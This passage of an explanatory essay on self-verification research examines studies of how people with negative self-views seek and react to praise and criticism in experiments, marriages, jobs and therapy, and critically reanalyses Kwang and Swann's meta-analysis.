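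In the remaining experiment, Swann and Read told some participants that the person they were about to meet liked them, told others that the person disliked them, and told a third group nothing. Participants generally drew out reactions that matched their self-views, especially when they expected the other person's impression of them to be wrong. Those who thought themselves likeable got especially warm reactions from people they believed disliked them, and those who thought themselves dislikeable got especially cool reactions from people they believed liked them.

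Self-enhancement can explain the first of these two results, since anyone who wants to be liked will make an effort with a person who dislikes them. The second is harder to explain this way, because the participants put off people who they thought liked them. Swann takes this as an effort to correct a mistaken impression, but it could also be nerves. A woman who thinks she is dislikeable and hears that a stranger likes her now has something to lose, and may be stiff and awkward without wanting to correct anybody. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the participants were trying to do as well as how the strangers reacted.

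Swann and Read's other 1981 paper comes closer to measuring what people want, because participants had to pay for feedback. They asked for feedback that confirmed their views of their own emotionality and assertiveness, and they paid more for it. Kaufman's objection about dominance also applies here, since being emotional is not obviously better than being unemotional.

Each of these habits affects the evidence a person sees next. Suppose Ruth answers her colleague by telling him about the invoices she lost in March. He now has a reason to think she is less organised, and he may check her work on the next project and find a mistake. His later opinion is real evidence, and he would give the same opinion to anyone who asked. Similarly, if she spends ten minutes on the paragraph about missed deadlines in her annual appraisal and one minute on the rest, she will probably remember the deadlines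 better. When the next compliment arrives, she will compare it with memories that are mostly about deadlines. The compliment will then seem wrong, so she will have a reason to doubt the person who gave it, and his opinion will count for less next time.

The process can occur even when the original belief is false. Swann concludes that people come to overestimate how much their social worlds support their self-views. That is a reasonable inference, but Swann and Read's experiments each examined one step, and none followed the same person through the whole process to see whether a small initial error grows.

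### Believing the criticism and feeling worse

In 1975, the psychologist Sidney Shrauger noticed a pattern in the conflicting research on praise. Results tended to favour consistency when researchers measured what people thought of an evaluation, such as whether it described them, and self-enhancement when they measured how people felt. But each study he reviewed had measured only one kind of reaction, so other differences between the studies might have explained the pattern.

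Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured how the same people judged feedback and how they felt after receiving it. They recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence, and dropped five who were suspicious of the procedure. Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in a handwritten assessment, which the researchers had composed beforehand. Half of the assessments described someone socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, and the other half described someone uncomfortable and anxious around them. The students then rated the assessment and filled in a checklist about their mood.

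| Self-view | Assessment received | Accuracy of the assessment (5 to 45) | Mood (0 to 89, higher is better) | Liking for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favourable | 32.5 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| Positive | Unfavourable | 10.5 | 55.1 | 7.0 |
| Negative | Favourable | 20.6 | 59.9 | 12.9 |
| Negative | Unfavourable | 29.2 | 52.0 | 10.1 |

Students rated an assessment as more accurate when it matched their self-views. Those with negative self-views thought the criticism more accurate than the praise, and the critic more competent than the admirer. They were also more inclined to attribute praise to something about the evaluator. Students were in a better mood after praise than after criticism, and their self-views did not reliably change this effect. Those who thought themselves socially inept believed the critic but were still more depressed, anxious and hostile than similar students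 who had received praise.

The criticised students felt worse than the praised ones, but the researchers did not measure mood before the assessment arrived, so it is unclear whether criticism lowered mood or praise raised it.

The table also shows that people with positive self-views were much more likely to discount feedback that did not fit. They rated unfavourable assessments 22 points less accurate than favourable ones, while people with negative self-views rated unfavourable assessments less than 9 points more accurate. Swann and colleagues point out that the "negative" group averaged 46 on the confidence questionnaire, only 2 points below the middle of the scale. These students had middling opinions of themselves, so it is not surprising that they found some truth in both assessments.

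The students' negative self-views may also have been accurate. Two observers who watched the speeches rated these students as less sociable and self-confident, and guessed better than chance who had low self-esteem. A student who accepted the unfavourable note may therefore have judged it correctly, as may the depressed participants who chose unfavourable profiles.

The students' certainty about their self-views had no effect on any of these reactions. This counts, though perhaps only mildly, against the idea that certainty determines how people treat feedback that contradicts their self-views. Certainty did affect what Swann and Ely's interviewees said to another person, but rating the accuracy of a note in private takes much less resolve.

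Like the studies in which people choose an evaluator, this one bears on whether people with negative self-views prefer their critics. Students with negative self-views liked the admirer better than the critic, by 12.9 to 10.1, but each had read only one assessment, so none compared the two. Liking someone is also different from wanting to hear more from him, as the depression studies showed.

The order of the questionnaires affected the students' reported moods, a result the researchers had not set out to find. When students filled in the mood checklist first, those who had received praise scored about 15 points better than those who had received criticism. When they rated the assessment first, the gap shrank to 5 points and was no longer reliable. Their beliefs about the assessment did not depend on the order. Either the feelings wore off within a few minutes or judging the assessment dulled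 them, and the experiment does not show which. In both cases, the students' beliefs about the assessment remained after the feelings had faded.

The experiment was a single study with 18 to 33 people in each group, but others have since looked for the same split. In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, 172 people received good or bad results on an anagram test. The researchers predicted that people's feelings would depend on how flattering the result was, and their judgements of its accuracy on how well it fitted their self-views. They also expected people to predict their next performance from both their existing self-views and the evidence. The results generally supported these predictions. Kwang and Swann found the split again when they pooled the literature, but Ayduk, in *Consistency over flattery*, considers that conclusion premature because the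 earlier research relied on self-reported feelings rather than measures such as blood pressure.

Swann and colleagues explain the split by proposing two partly independent systems, a fast one that reacts to threats and a slow one that compares feedback with the self-view. They argue that psychologists should therefore stop assuming that a single system oversees the mind and removes its inconsistencies.

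The findings don't necessarily mean that people's beliefs and feelings conflict when they hear criticism that fits a negative self-view. Often they believe something they wish were false, like a man who has long suspected that he has a serious illness and who believes the doctor who confirms it and feels dreadful.

Joanne Wood and colleagues reported in 2005 that people with low self-esteem can become anxious after a success. This seems to contradict the 1987 experiment, in which students with negative self-views were less anxious after praise than after criticism. The praise may have been easier to dismiss than a success. It was a stranger's opinion of how the students looked while reading aloud behind soundproof glass, and they could enjoy it without believing it. A success is harder to attribute to a poor judge of character because the person achieved it herself, and it may lead other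 people to expect more of her.

Swann similarly reports, citing a 1996 manuscript he wrote with Elizabeth Pinel, that people become anxious when they receive disconfirming feedback they cannot easily dismiss. If so, discounting a compliment protects a person's self-view and also spares her anxiety, which gives her a reason to keep discounting compliments even though they are pleasant to hear.

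## What keeps a negative self-view in place and what changes it

People can forget a stranger's compliment within a week, but a spouse repeats an opinion for years and knows them too well to be dismissed as guessing. If people want others to confirm their self-views, that desire should be easiest to see in lasting relationships.

### Marriage and dating

In 1994 Swann, Chris De La Ronde and Gregory Hixon asked dating and married people to rate themselves and their partners on qualities such as intelligence, and to rate their relationship. Dating people felt closer to partners who thought highly of them, regardless of their own self-views, while married people felt closest to partners who saw them as they saw themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann report that married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them. In another sample of married people, De La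 Ronde and Swann found in 1998 that people tended to feel closer to spouses who shared their view of themselves.

The researchers could not assign people to spouses, so they could not establish that people who think badly of themselves find an admiring spouse hard to live with. Closeness may instead bring a spouse's view of someone into line with that person's self-view. Close couples tend to talk, so a husband will know that his wife thinks she is a poor driver and may have come to agree. A more distant husband may still see her as he did when they married.

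In other studies of married people, however, Murray, Holmes and Griffin found in 1996, and again in 2000, that people were more satisfied with their marriages the more favourably their spouses saw them, whether or not the spouse's opinion matched their own. Kwang and Swann put this down to the questionnaire, which asked about qualities such as warmth and thoughtfulness. A woman can be devoted to a husband she thinks is hopeless at maths, but if she thinks him cold and thoughtless, he has reason to worry about the marriage and may want her to think better of him even if he agrees with her.

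Neff and Karney (2005) measured specific and global self-views in two groups of couples. Marriages lasted slightly better when people's spouses agreed with their specific self-views, but agreement about a person's overall worth made almost no difference.

Kwang and Swann converted all these results into correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The "favourable view" column below shows how strongly the success of the relationship correlated with how highly the partner thought of the person. The "matching view" column shows how strongly it correlated with how far the partner agreed with the person's self-view.

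| Study | Sample | Outcome | Favourable view | Matching view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon, dating | 179 | Closeness | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon, married | 165 | Closeness | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| De La Ronde and Swann, married | 160 | Closeness | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Murray, Holmes and Griffin, married, 1996 | 178 | Satisfaction | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Murray, Holmes and Griffin, married, 2000 | 105 | Satisfaction | 0.60 | −0.01 |
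| Neff and Karney, specific self-views | 82 and 169 | Staying married | 0.07 and 0.04 | 0.14 and 0.17 |
| Neff and Karney, global self-views | 82 and 169 | Staying married | 0.08 and 0.03 | 0.03 and −0.06 |

Some dating people want to be both admired and known, so it is too simple to say that dating people want the first and married people the second. Katz and Beach (2000) found that among 198 dating people, commitment was closely related to a partner's favourable opinion (0.55) and even more closely related to an opinion that matched the person's self-view (0.88, which is extraordinarily high for research of this kind).

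Burke and Harrod (2005), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, followed newly married couples for three years to see how people react when a spouse rates them differently from how they rate themselves. Overall, the results strongly supported the view that being overrated by a spouse upsets people, just as being underrated does. Mismatched couples were also more likely to separate or divorce, but Kwang and Swann calculated a correlation of only 0.12. If one couple in five separated, for example, a correlation of that size would mean that about 25% of the worse-matched half and about 15% of the better-matched half did, so most of the mismatched couples would still be together.

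### When criticism means rejection

Kwang and Swann call dating relationships "extended qualifying exams". Someone criticised by a new boyfriend may fear that he is about to leave, whereas criticism from a husband of ten years probably doesn't mean that he is. On this account, dating people accept praise they consider undeserved because the risk of rejection is high. This fits a 2006 finding by Campbell, Lackenbauer and Muise that the longer couples had been together, the more they preferred confirmation of their self-views to praise, even when those views were negative.

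Another reason Swann has suggested is that undeserved praise troubles people only when it comes from someone who ought to know better. A new boyfriend who thinks Ruth is organised has not yet seen how messy her kitchen is. Spouses know more than dates and are also less likely to leave, so comparing dating and married couples cannot separate the two explanations. A laboratory experiment can, if the researchers vary the risk of rejection while the evaluator remains a stranger.

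In four studies, Rudich and Vallacher (1999, *To belong or to self-enhance?*) had participants choose between two people who differed in what they thought of the participant's personality and in whether they wanted to get to know the participant. People with high self-esteem tended to choose whoever praised their personality, while those with low self-esteem tended to choose whoever wanted a relationship, whatever that person thought of their personality.

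In the second of these studies, participants had reason to think that the critic would reject them, and the usual pattern reversed. People with low self-esteem leaned towards the favourable evaluator more than people with high self-esteem did. Kwang and Swann calculate a self-verification effect of −0.62 for this study, which had 50 participants, compared with 0.36 for the first, which had 47.

Kwang and Swann left the second study out of their main analysis because someone who rejects you cannot go on confirming your self-view. That is true, but a simpler reason to avoid such a person is that most people would rather not be rejected. Kwang and Swann allow for this too when they suggest that a need for close relationships can override the wish for confirmation.

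Later experiments also suggest that acceptance matters a great deal to people with low self-esteem. Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg (2006), in *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*, found that people with high self-esteem chose a rejecting evaluator more often than people with low self-esteem did. In their second experiment, every evaluator was critical, but some were accepting and some had high social status. Only people with high self-esteem chose a rejecting evaluator of high status over an accepting one of low status, apparently because they could tolerate rejection by someone important.

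These experiments support the idea of rejection risk because the researchers varied the risk themselves. The marriage studies are weaker evidence because Kwang and Swann used the traits on a questionnaire to infer how worrying a spouse's criticism would be, and did so after the results had been published. They may well be right, but fear of divorce isn't needed to explain Murray, Holmes and Griffin's results, since it is unpleasant when your husband thinks you are cold, and he probably treats you accordingly.

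Swann suggests that people with negative self-views may want others to confirm their particular shortcomings while accepting them as people. Ruth would like a husband who knows that she loses invoices and is glad to be married to her anyway. Such a husband may be hard to find, because people tend to feel that a partner's shortcomings reflect on them, and some come to reject the partner altogether. Someone who chooses a spouse for his low opinion of her therefore risks being rejected as well as criticized.

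At worst, a woman with a negative self-view risks violence from her partner. Swann cites research he and Buckner presented in 1995, in which women with low self-esteem were especially likely to marry hostile, arrogant and dictatorial men, and women involved with such men were especially likely to report physical abuse. This is not evidence that the women wanted abuse, because, as Kwang and Swann point out, a person can think badly of herself without expecting or wanting a partner to hurt her. Abuse also lowers self-esteem, so some of the women may have had higher self-esteem before they met these men.

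### Roommates and employers

Swann and Pelham (2002), in *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?*, asked college students about their self-views, their roommates and whether they wanted to go on living together. Students who were sure of their self-views, or thought them important, preferred roommates who shared those views, and made plans to find a new roommate if theirs thought better or worse of them than they did of themselves. Other students showed no such preference. Across all 227 students, wanting to stay with a roommate correlated only weakly with the roommate's view matching the student's own (0.13) or being favourable (0.14).

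An employer's opinion is harder to see, but people can infer some of it from how the employer treats them. Fair treatment implies respect, which a person with low self-esteem may not expect. In 2007 Wiesenfeld, Swann, Brockner and Bartel published a study of how workers respond to fair procedures. According to UT Austin's *Work of psychologist featured in Washington Post* (2007), people with high self-esteem preferred to work for companies that treated them fairly, while those with low self-esteem did not feel more committed to such companies. Ashokkumar and Swann cite this as a case of people tolerating "exploitative employers", but that goes further than the result, because someone can be indifferent to how fairly her company makes decisions and still object to exploitation.

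Pay gives a more direct measure, since a raise usually means that an employer thinks well of someone's work. Schroeder, Josephs and Swann measured the self-esteem of 7,758 college students, obtained records of their quarterly earnings from each employer between 1994 and 1999, and looked at how long the students stayed with their original employer. For the first two years, self-esteem made no difference to how wages affected staying. After that, people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their pay was rising, and people with low self-esteem were more likely to stay if it was not.

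Swann thinks that an employer's good opinion begins to bother people with low self-esteem once the employer has had time to know better. He considers whether these people were bad at their jobs and left because they were fired or felt overwhelmed. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how able the students thought they were, which is related to actual ability. But a raise often comes with more responsibility, so someone who doubts herself might leave to avoid the work, not because the extra money contradicts her self-view. The study is still valuable because it records what people did over several years, whereas most of the laboratory evidence concerns a single choice.

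Working with people who know your faults also has practical advantages. In the study of MBA students mentioned earlier, students whose groups saw them as they saw themselves by the middle of the semester felt more connected to their group at the end of the semester and did better on creative tasks such as devising a marketing plan. This held for negative as well as positive self-views. Swann's explanation is that people who feel understood are more willing to offer ideas. Ruth's reputation for disorganisation may therefore make her working life more pleasant, which gives her less reason to question whether she is disorganised.

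### Who helps a self-view survive

In 1985 Swann and Predmore tested whether a partner can protect a self-view from a challenge. They brought couples into the laboratory, separated them, and asked each person to rate the other on several traits. The ratings showed which participants had a "congruent" partner, one who saw them as they saw themselves. Each participant then sat with either her partner or a stranger. An experimenter brought in an evaluation, supposedly from an independent source, that contradicted the participant's self-view. The participant read it and rated herself again.

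Participants who read the evaluation beside a partner who saw them as they saw themselves changed their self-ratings less than those who read it beside a stranger or a partner who saw them differently. This was equally true of positive and negative self-views. If Ruth thinks she is disorganised, a partner who agrees can help her dismiss a compliment about how organised she is.

The researchers did not assign couples to be congruent. A person who is very sure of her self-view is probably easier for her partner to describe and harder to sway, so her certainty might explain both the couple's congruence and her resistance to change. The comparison with strangers makes this less likely, as long as the people who sat with strangers were otherwise similar. The experiment lasted a single session, so it cannot show how long the protection lasts or whether the partners did anything besides being there.

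Partners may have their own reasons for wanting a person to stay the same. De La Ronde and Swann use the term "partner verification" for people's efforts to restore their image of a spouse after something has shattered it. For example, a husband who has managed the household accounts for twenty years because his wife is thought to be bad with money would have a lot to rearrange if she turned out to be good with it.

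For Swann, this is the main lesson for therapists. He imagines a woman whose therapist helps her see her strengths and take some pride in them, and who then goes home to a contemptuous husband. Even if her new self-view survives his contempt, he may press her to go back to how she was or to give up therapy. On this view, treating only the patient leaves part of the problem unaddressed, and it would make sense to involve her family or help her find people who think better of her.

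Admirers can also stop offering praise. *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback* (Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research in which people with low self-esteem reacted badly to compliments from their partners. Partners may then learn to "walk on eggshells" around them. If Ruth's husband stops praising her because it upsets her, she has less reason to revise her opinion of herself.

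### Doubt, agreement and exaggeration

Self-views are easier to change when people are unsure of them. Swann and Ely's interviewers could sway people who were unsure how extraverted they were, and Swann and Pelham's unsure students did not mind roommates who saw them differently. Such roommates can change a student's self-views over a semester. McNulty and Swann (1994), in *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships*, studied 69 pairs of new roommates and then another 95 pairs. They found that students brought roommates round to their self-views, but also that a roommate's first impressions, whether positive or negative, predicted later changes in a student's self-views. Few pairs showed both effects, so any influence within a pair tended to run one way.

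This suggests that it is better to challenge a negative self-view early, before years of evidence have made a person sure of it. That is little help to someone like Tara Westover, who was already certain she was worthless by the time a professor praised her. A therapist can start by agreeing with such a person's negative self-view.

In 1992, Finn and Tonsager first established warm and supportive relationships with people who were waiting for therapy, then gave them feedback from a personality questionnaire that confirmed how they saw themselves. Some of the feedback was bleak, and a patient might hear that she was depressed, angry and obsessional. Two weeks later, the people who had received feedback had fewer psychological problems and higher self-esteem than a group who had received none. Swann summarises what they seemed to have gained as "you seem to know all my shortcomings but still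 like me".

Swann offers two explanations for the improvement. Patients who hear that they have judged themselves correctly may feel competent in at least one respect, and they may feel less alone because someone took the trouble to understand them. Therapists are also well placed to confirm faults without rejecting the person, because they do not feel that a patient's faults reflect on the therapist. But since the comparison group received no feedback, warmth and attention alone could have produced the improvement. To show that confirmation mattered, researchers would need a third group that received equally warm feedback that did not fit their self-views.

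Another method changes a person's mind by using her resistance. Swann, Pelham and Chidester tested it in 1988 on political attitudes. They asked conservative participants questions that assumed views more conservative than their own, such as "Why do you think men always make better bosses than women?" Even staunch conservatives objected to the word "always", and to do so they had to say something fairly liberal, perhaps that some women make excellent bosses. After hearing themselves say this, they shifted their attitudes in a liberal direction.

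The last step relies on the idea that people learn what they think partly by noticing what they say and do. Arguing back had helped Swann and Hill's participants keep their self-views. But the 1988 questions implied views more extreme than people's own, so people who argued against them ended up with less extreme views than they had started with.

Some therapists use the same trick on self-views. They might describe an unassertive patient as a complete doormat, hoping that she will protest. If she does, she has just acted assertively and may begin to believe she can. A therapist could ask Ruth why she has never finished anything on time. She would probably call this unfair and bring up the conference, which she had dismissed as luck when her colleague praised her for it.

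The method is limited because the therapist has to exaggerate beyond what the patient believes, and a severely depressed person who believes that she is worthless leaves very little room for exaggeration. She may agree with the therapist. She may also conclude that the therapist despises her, and the experiments on rejection suggest that people with low self-esteem are especially wary of that. The evidence for the method also concerns opinions about women as bosses, which most people can revise with less upheaval than their opinions of themselves.

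### Making praise easier to accept

Several researchers have looked for ways to present praise so that people with low self-esteem will believe it. In three studies reported in *More Than Words* (2007), Marigold, Holmes and Ross asked people to recall a recent compliment from a romantic partner, and had some of them write about why their partner admired them and what it meant. This encourages a general reading of the compliment ("She appreciates that I am thoughtful"), whereas people with low self-esteem otherwise tend to treat it as a single event ("She said I was thoughtful"). Participants with low self-esteem who did this exercise felt as good about the compliment, themselves and the relationship as people with high self-esteem did. Ashokkumar and Swann report that the effects were still evident two weeks later. A 2010 follow-up found that the exercise also made people with low self-esteem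 react less negatively to threats to the relationship.

This is a large effect for a short piece of writing, since it closed the gap between the two groups. Zunick, Fazio and Vasey found something similar for successes in *Directed Abstraction*. They asked participants to write about why they had succeeded at something in the past, such as giving a good speech. People with negative self-views who did this drew broader conclusions from the success, rated their ability higher, and kept trying after a later failure. *Abstract "why" Thoughts About Success Lead to Greater Positive Generalization* (2015), an online experiment with 222 people who took part in sport, also reports that thinking about why a success happened led people to generalise more from it.

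Kille, Eibach and colleagues (2017) found that when people with low self-esteem thought about a partner's compliment concretely, as a remark about one thing they had done, they enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. They enjoyed it less when they thought about it abstractly.

Abstract thinking about oneself can help. Zunick and colleagues' participants benefited from it when they were thinking about their own abilities. Whether people are thinking about a partner's feelings or their own character therefore doesn't fully explain when abstract thinking helps and when it hurts. That distinction would fit Ruth, who is thinking about her husband when she considers why he admires her, but who will soon ask whether she is organised if she thinks about what it means to be an organised person.

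Ashokkumar and Swann's explanation is that the instructions lead people to start from different assumptions. A person who has to explain why she succeeded, or why her partner admires her, assumes that she did and he does, and only has to supply reasons. A person who thinks about the general meaning of a compliment does not start from that assumption, so she compares the compliment with her self-view and finds that they conflict. Concrete thinking avoids the comparison. Ruth, for example, can be pleased that she ran one conference well without deciding whether she is organised.

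This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Researchers could test it directly by giving people with low self-esteem the same compliment with both kinds of abstract instruction. Another difficulty for the theory is that "Explain why you succeeded" is a leading question, and Swann and Ely found that people who are sure of their self-views resist leading questions. The exercise should therefore work least well for people who are surest that they are no good, who need it most. Researchers could check this by measuring, before the exercise, how certain people are of their self-views.

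The two kinds of exercise may also serve different purposes. Concrete thinking lets a person enjoy praise without reconsidering her self-view, so there is little reason to expect that view to change. The directed exercises ask her to generalise, which is riskier but could in principle improve her opinion of herself.

Whether people accept praise also depends on who gives it and what it is about. *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*, by Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs, reports four studies in which people with low self-esteem were less likely to accept positive feedback from themselves than from someone else, but accepted negative feedback equally from both. Ruth is therefore unlikely to benefit from telling herself in the mirror each morning that she is organised. The writing exercises may avoid this problem because the experimenter tells her that she succeeded, and she only has to explain why.

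Hoplock and colleagues asked 241 students in relationships to imagine a partner calling someone "really intelligent and hard-working" after an unexpectedly high exam mark. Some imagined that the compliment was for them, and others that it was for a person called Jamie. The researchers combined ratings of how deserved, sincere and meaningful the compliment would seem. Among students with low self-esteem, the combined rating was about 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale when the compliment was for them than when it was for Jamie. They knew how people usually take a compliment but did not expect to react that way themselves.

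The researchers also predicted that such compliments would leave students with low self-esteem less happy in their relationships. The results were in that direction, but the main test was not significant (p = 0.076), and the students were imagining the scene. The next two experiments used invented personality test results. After favourable results, people with low self-esteem were equally interested in more praise and in criticism, and those more willing to seek criticism had poorer well-being. But when the further praise concerned something they were good at, they sought it and felt better for it.

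This fits the 1989 studies, in which people with low self-esteem most wanted to hear about their best traits. So Ruth's manager might do better to begin by telling her she is good with clients, which she already believes. She will accept that, and she may later be more willing to hear that clients like her because she always gets back to them on time.

### Lasting change

Ashokkumar and Swann concluded in 2020 that methods of framing praise had shown only short-term effects, and that after decades of research psychologists still knew "precious little" about how to raise self-esteem permanently. Marigold and colleagues' exercise and Finn and Tonsager's feedback both had effects two weeks later, which is too long for a passing good mood to explain. But a self-view formed over twenty years could easily return after two months.

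Ashokkumar and Swann propose that people might change while they are dating, when even those with negative self-views welcome admiration. People who kept accepting it for long enough might begin to see themselves as their partners do. Ashokkumar and Swann do not say how to persuade people to do this. They think people accept the admiration because they are not yet sure of the partner, so the chance to change would tend to disappear as the relationship became secure. Deliberately keeping someone insecure would be a questionable way to improve her self-esteem.

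Swann does not seem to have tested the idea himself. His *Vita* (2026), which lists his publications up to August of that year, has no title after 2020 that reports a trial of changing people's self-views. Most of his recent work concerns identity fusion, a strong feeling of oneness with a group. Other researchers may have run trials of changing self-views.

Tara Westover came to think better of herself. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, it took years of support from people close to her, psychotherapy and success in her career. She also got away from the relatives who had taught her that she was worthless. Because all of this happened to one person over the same years, we can't tell from her story which part made the difference.

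## How the wish for confirmation compares in strength with the wish for praise

Psychologists disagree about whether the wish for praise always outweighs the wish for confirmation when the two conflict. Both sides accept that people like praise. Ashokkumar and Swann write that people report liking favourable feedback more than unfavourable feedback, even when it seems too favourable.

Kwang and Swann tried to settle which wish is stronger with a meta-analysis, in which researchers convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them, giving larger studies more weight. For each study, they calculated one correlation for self-enhancement and one for self-verification.

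### How Kwang and Swann score the two motives

In a hypothetical study, 100 people with positive self-views and 100 with negative ones choose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. In the positive group 90 people choose the favourable evaluator, and in the negative group 55 do. That makes 145 of the 200, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Kwang and Swann would count this surplus as self-enhancement and the gap between the groups, 90% against 55%, as self-verification. Expressed as correlations, the surplus is about 0.45 and the gap about 0.39.

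This imaginary study therefore counts as good evidence for self-verification under their rules, even though most people with negative self-views chose the admirer. Kwang and Swann defend the rule by arguing that an evaluation can be favourable and still not match a self-view. That is reasonable, but it means anything that makes people with low self-esteem less keen on praise will count as self-verification, including fear of what the admirer will expect of them next.

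The scoring can also underrate self-verification. As in the 1987 experiment, many people in the "negative" groups have only middling opinions of themselves. If one of them thinks she is fairly sociable and picks the evaluator who agrees, she has confirmed her self-view, but her choice counts as self-enhancement.

That score also depends on whom the researchers recruit. In the study of clinical depression by Giesler and colleagues, 44 of the 73 participants chose the unfavourable profile, and Kwang and Swann give the study a self-enhancement score of −0.21. But 53 of the 73 had low self-esteem or depression. If half of the participants had had high self-esteem, and each group had chosen in the same proportions, the two profiles would have been chosen almost equally often and the score would have been about zero.

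A self-verification score can also be negative, when people with negative self-views want praise more than other people do. Swann and colleagues called this possibility compensatory self-enhancement. They reasoned that people who rarely hear praise might want it more, but in 1989 they found little evidence for this. In the meta-analysis, it appears mainly in close relationships. For example, the score was −0.19 among 196 dating people whom Murray, Holmes and Griffin studied in 1996.

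### The pooled results

Kwang and Swann sorted the studies by what the researchers had measured. The table gives their averages, which leave out studies they considered unfair tests.

| What the researchers measured | Studies | People | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about feedback, such as its accuracy | 38 | about 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Feelings after feedback | 25 | 4,112 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
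| Choosing or seeking feedback | 19 | 1,624 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Relationships with low rejection risk | 5 | 862 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Relationships with high rejection risk | 10 | 1,529 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour towards the evaluator | 1 | 24 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Self-verification influences beliefs more strongly, while self-enhancement influences feelings more strongly, as Shrauger found in 1975. The two motives are close in strength when people seek feedback. Kwang and Swann conclude that both are powerful and that neither is the "master" of the other.

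The last row rests on a single study, Swann and Hill's experiment on dominance, and Kwang and Swann say that one study is not enough to support a conclusion. They began with six studies but dropped four that had measured how long people persisted at a task, because someone may persist either out of enjoyment or to prove the feedback wrong. They dropped another because it had not varied whether the feedback was favourable. Within the other rows, the figures for attention and for memory also come from one study each, with 64 and 22 people respectively.

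If a single experiment with two equal groups had produced the average correlations for feedback seeking, about 73% of people with positive self-views and 49% of people with negative self-views would have chosen praise. On average, then, people with negative self-views neither prefer praise nor avoid it. The evidence for self-verification is somewhat stronger in studies where participants had to choose which feedback to read. The average correlations in those studies were 0.32 for self-verification and 0.18 for self-enhancement, which would mean that about 57% of people with negative self-views chose the criticism. When participants instead rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, self-enhancement was stronger, at 0.41 compared with 0.27 for self-verification.

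Self-verification was also more consistent across studies than self-enhancement. In 18 of the 19 studies of feedback seeking, people with positive self-views sought praise more than people with negative self-views did, and the remaining study showed no difference. The self-enhancement scores for the same studies ranged from −0.21 to 0.90.

### Checking the averages

Kwang and Swann tested whether the gap between the two motives was larger than chance would produce, and reported very strong evidence that it was in every row they tested. For feedback seeking, where the averages are 0.25 and 0.22, they put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in a thousand. This is hard to believe, and seems to come from a mistake about what to count.

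The difference between the two scores in each study averaged 0.028 in favour of self-verification, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across the 19 studies. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 19 gives a standard error of 0.057, a measure of the uncertainty in the average. The average difference is only about half that size. The published figures match a calculation that divides by the square root of 1,624, the number of participants, as if each person had supplied a separate comparison of the two motives.

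The next table gives the size of each gap relative to its uncertainty, first as published and then with studies as the unit of analysis. The correction is rough because a full reanalysis would weight the studies, but the differences are large.

| What the researchers measured | Motive ahead | Ratio as published | Ratio counting studies | Ratio needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about feedback | Self-verification | 17.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
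| Feelings after feedback | Self-enhancement | 39.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Choosing or seeking feedback | Self-verification | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Relationships, low rejection risk | Self-verification | 49.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Relationships, high rejection risk | Self-enhancement | 33.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

After the correction, self-enhancement is still the stronger motive for feelings and for relationships with a high risk of rejection. Self-verification is still stronger only for relationships with a low risk of rejection, a result based on five studies. The two motives are equally strong for feedback seeking, which is the central evidence for the theory. The correction concerns only the relative strength of the motives, and the consistent direction of the 19 studies is still good reason to think that self-views affect what people choose.

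The figures for beliefs are also odd. Kwang and Swann write that self-enhancement was stronger than self-verification when people judged the accuracy of feedback, yet their averages for accuracy are 0.33 for self-verification and 0.31 for self-enhancement. Before the exclusions, the averages were 0.20 and 0.27, which fits the statement, and the number of people in the test matches the full set of studies. They seem to have recalculated the averages after the exclusions without rerunning the tests.

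A few exclusions changed which motive came out ahead on accuracy. The largest study Kwang and Swann removed, by Anseel and Lievens, had 389 participants and a self-verification score slightly below zero. There is a decent case for leaving it out, because it asked people how useful the feedback was for improving themselves, and people can find feedback useful without thinking it describes them well. Kwang and Swann also removed studies that would have supported their own position. Two experiments by Chen, Chen and Shaw had self-verification scores of 0.35 and 0.40, but measured only negative self-views.

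The treatment of relationship studies affects the comparison more. Among studies with low rejection risk, the averages before exclusions were 0.17 for self-verification and 0.15 for self-enhancement. Self-verification's lead widened when Kwang and Swann removed two studies. One, with 265 people, had a self-enhancement score of 0.65, and they removed it because the researchers had asked people what they thought their spouses thought of them, without asking the spouses. The other, with 460 people, had measured agreement about the roles of husband and wife. If all the relationship results they kept are pooled instead of divided by rejection risk, self-enhancement leads by about 0.22 to 0.12. Readers who accept their account of rejection risk will therefore see two clear and opposite patterns in these data, while those who doubt it will see a stronger wish for praise.

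A single study can also change an average considerably. Without Katz and Beach's dating study, which has a self-verification score of 0.88, the average for high-risk relationships would be −0.04 instead of 0.08. The same 198 people also appear in the row for feelings, where their score is 0.87. An experiment by Silvera and Seger has a self-enhancement score of 0.90, and without it the average for feedback seeking would be 0.19 instead of 0.22.

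Many of the scores are exactly 0.00. Real data seldom produce a perfect zero, so these scores probably mean that the original article reported an effect as non-significant without giving a figure. In the 1987 experiment with the one-way mirror, the gap in mood between praised and criticised students was 12 points for those with positive self-views and 8 for those with negative ones. Kwang and Swann score this as zero for self-verification. Scoring effects this way lowers the estimate for self-verification in the row for feelings, where 8 of the 25 scores are zero, and for self-enhancement in the row for feedback seeking, where 6 of 19 are.

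### Who ran the studies

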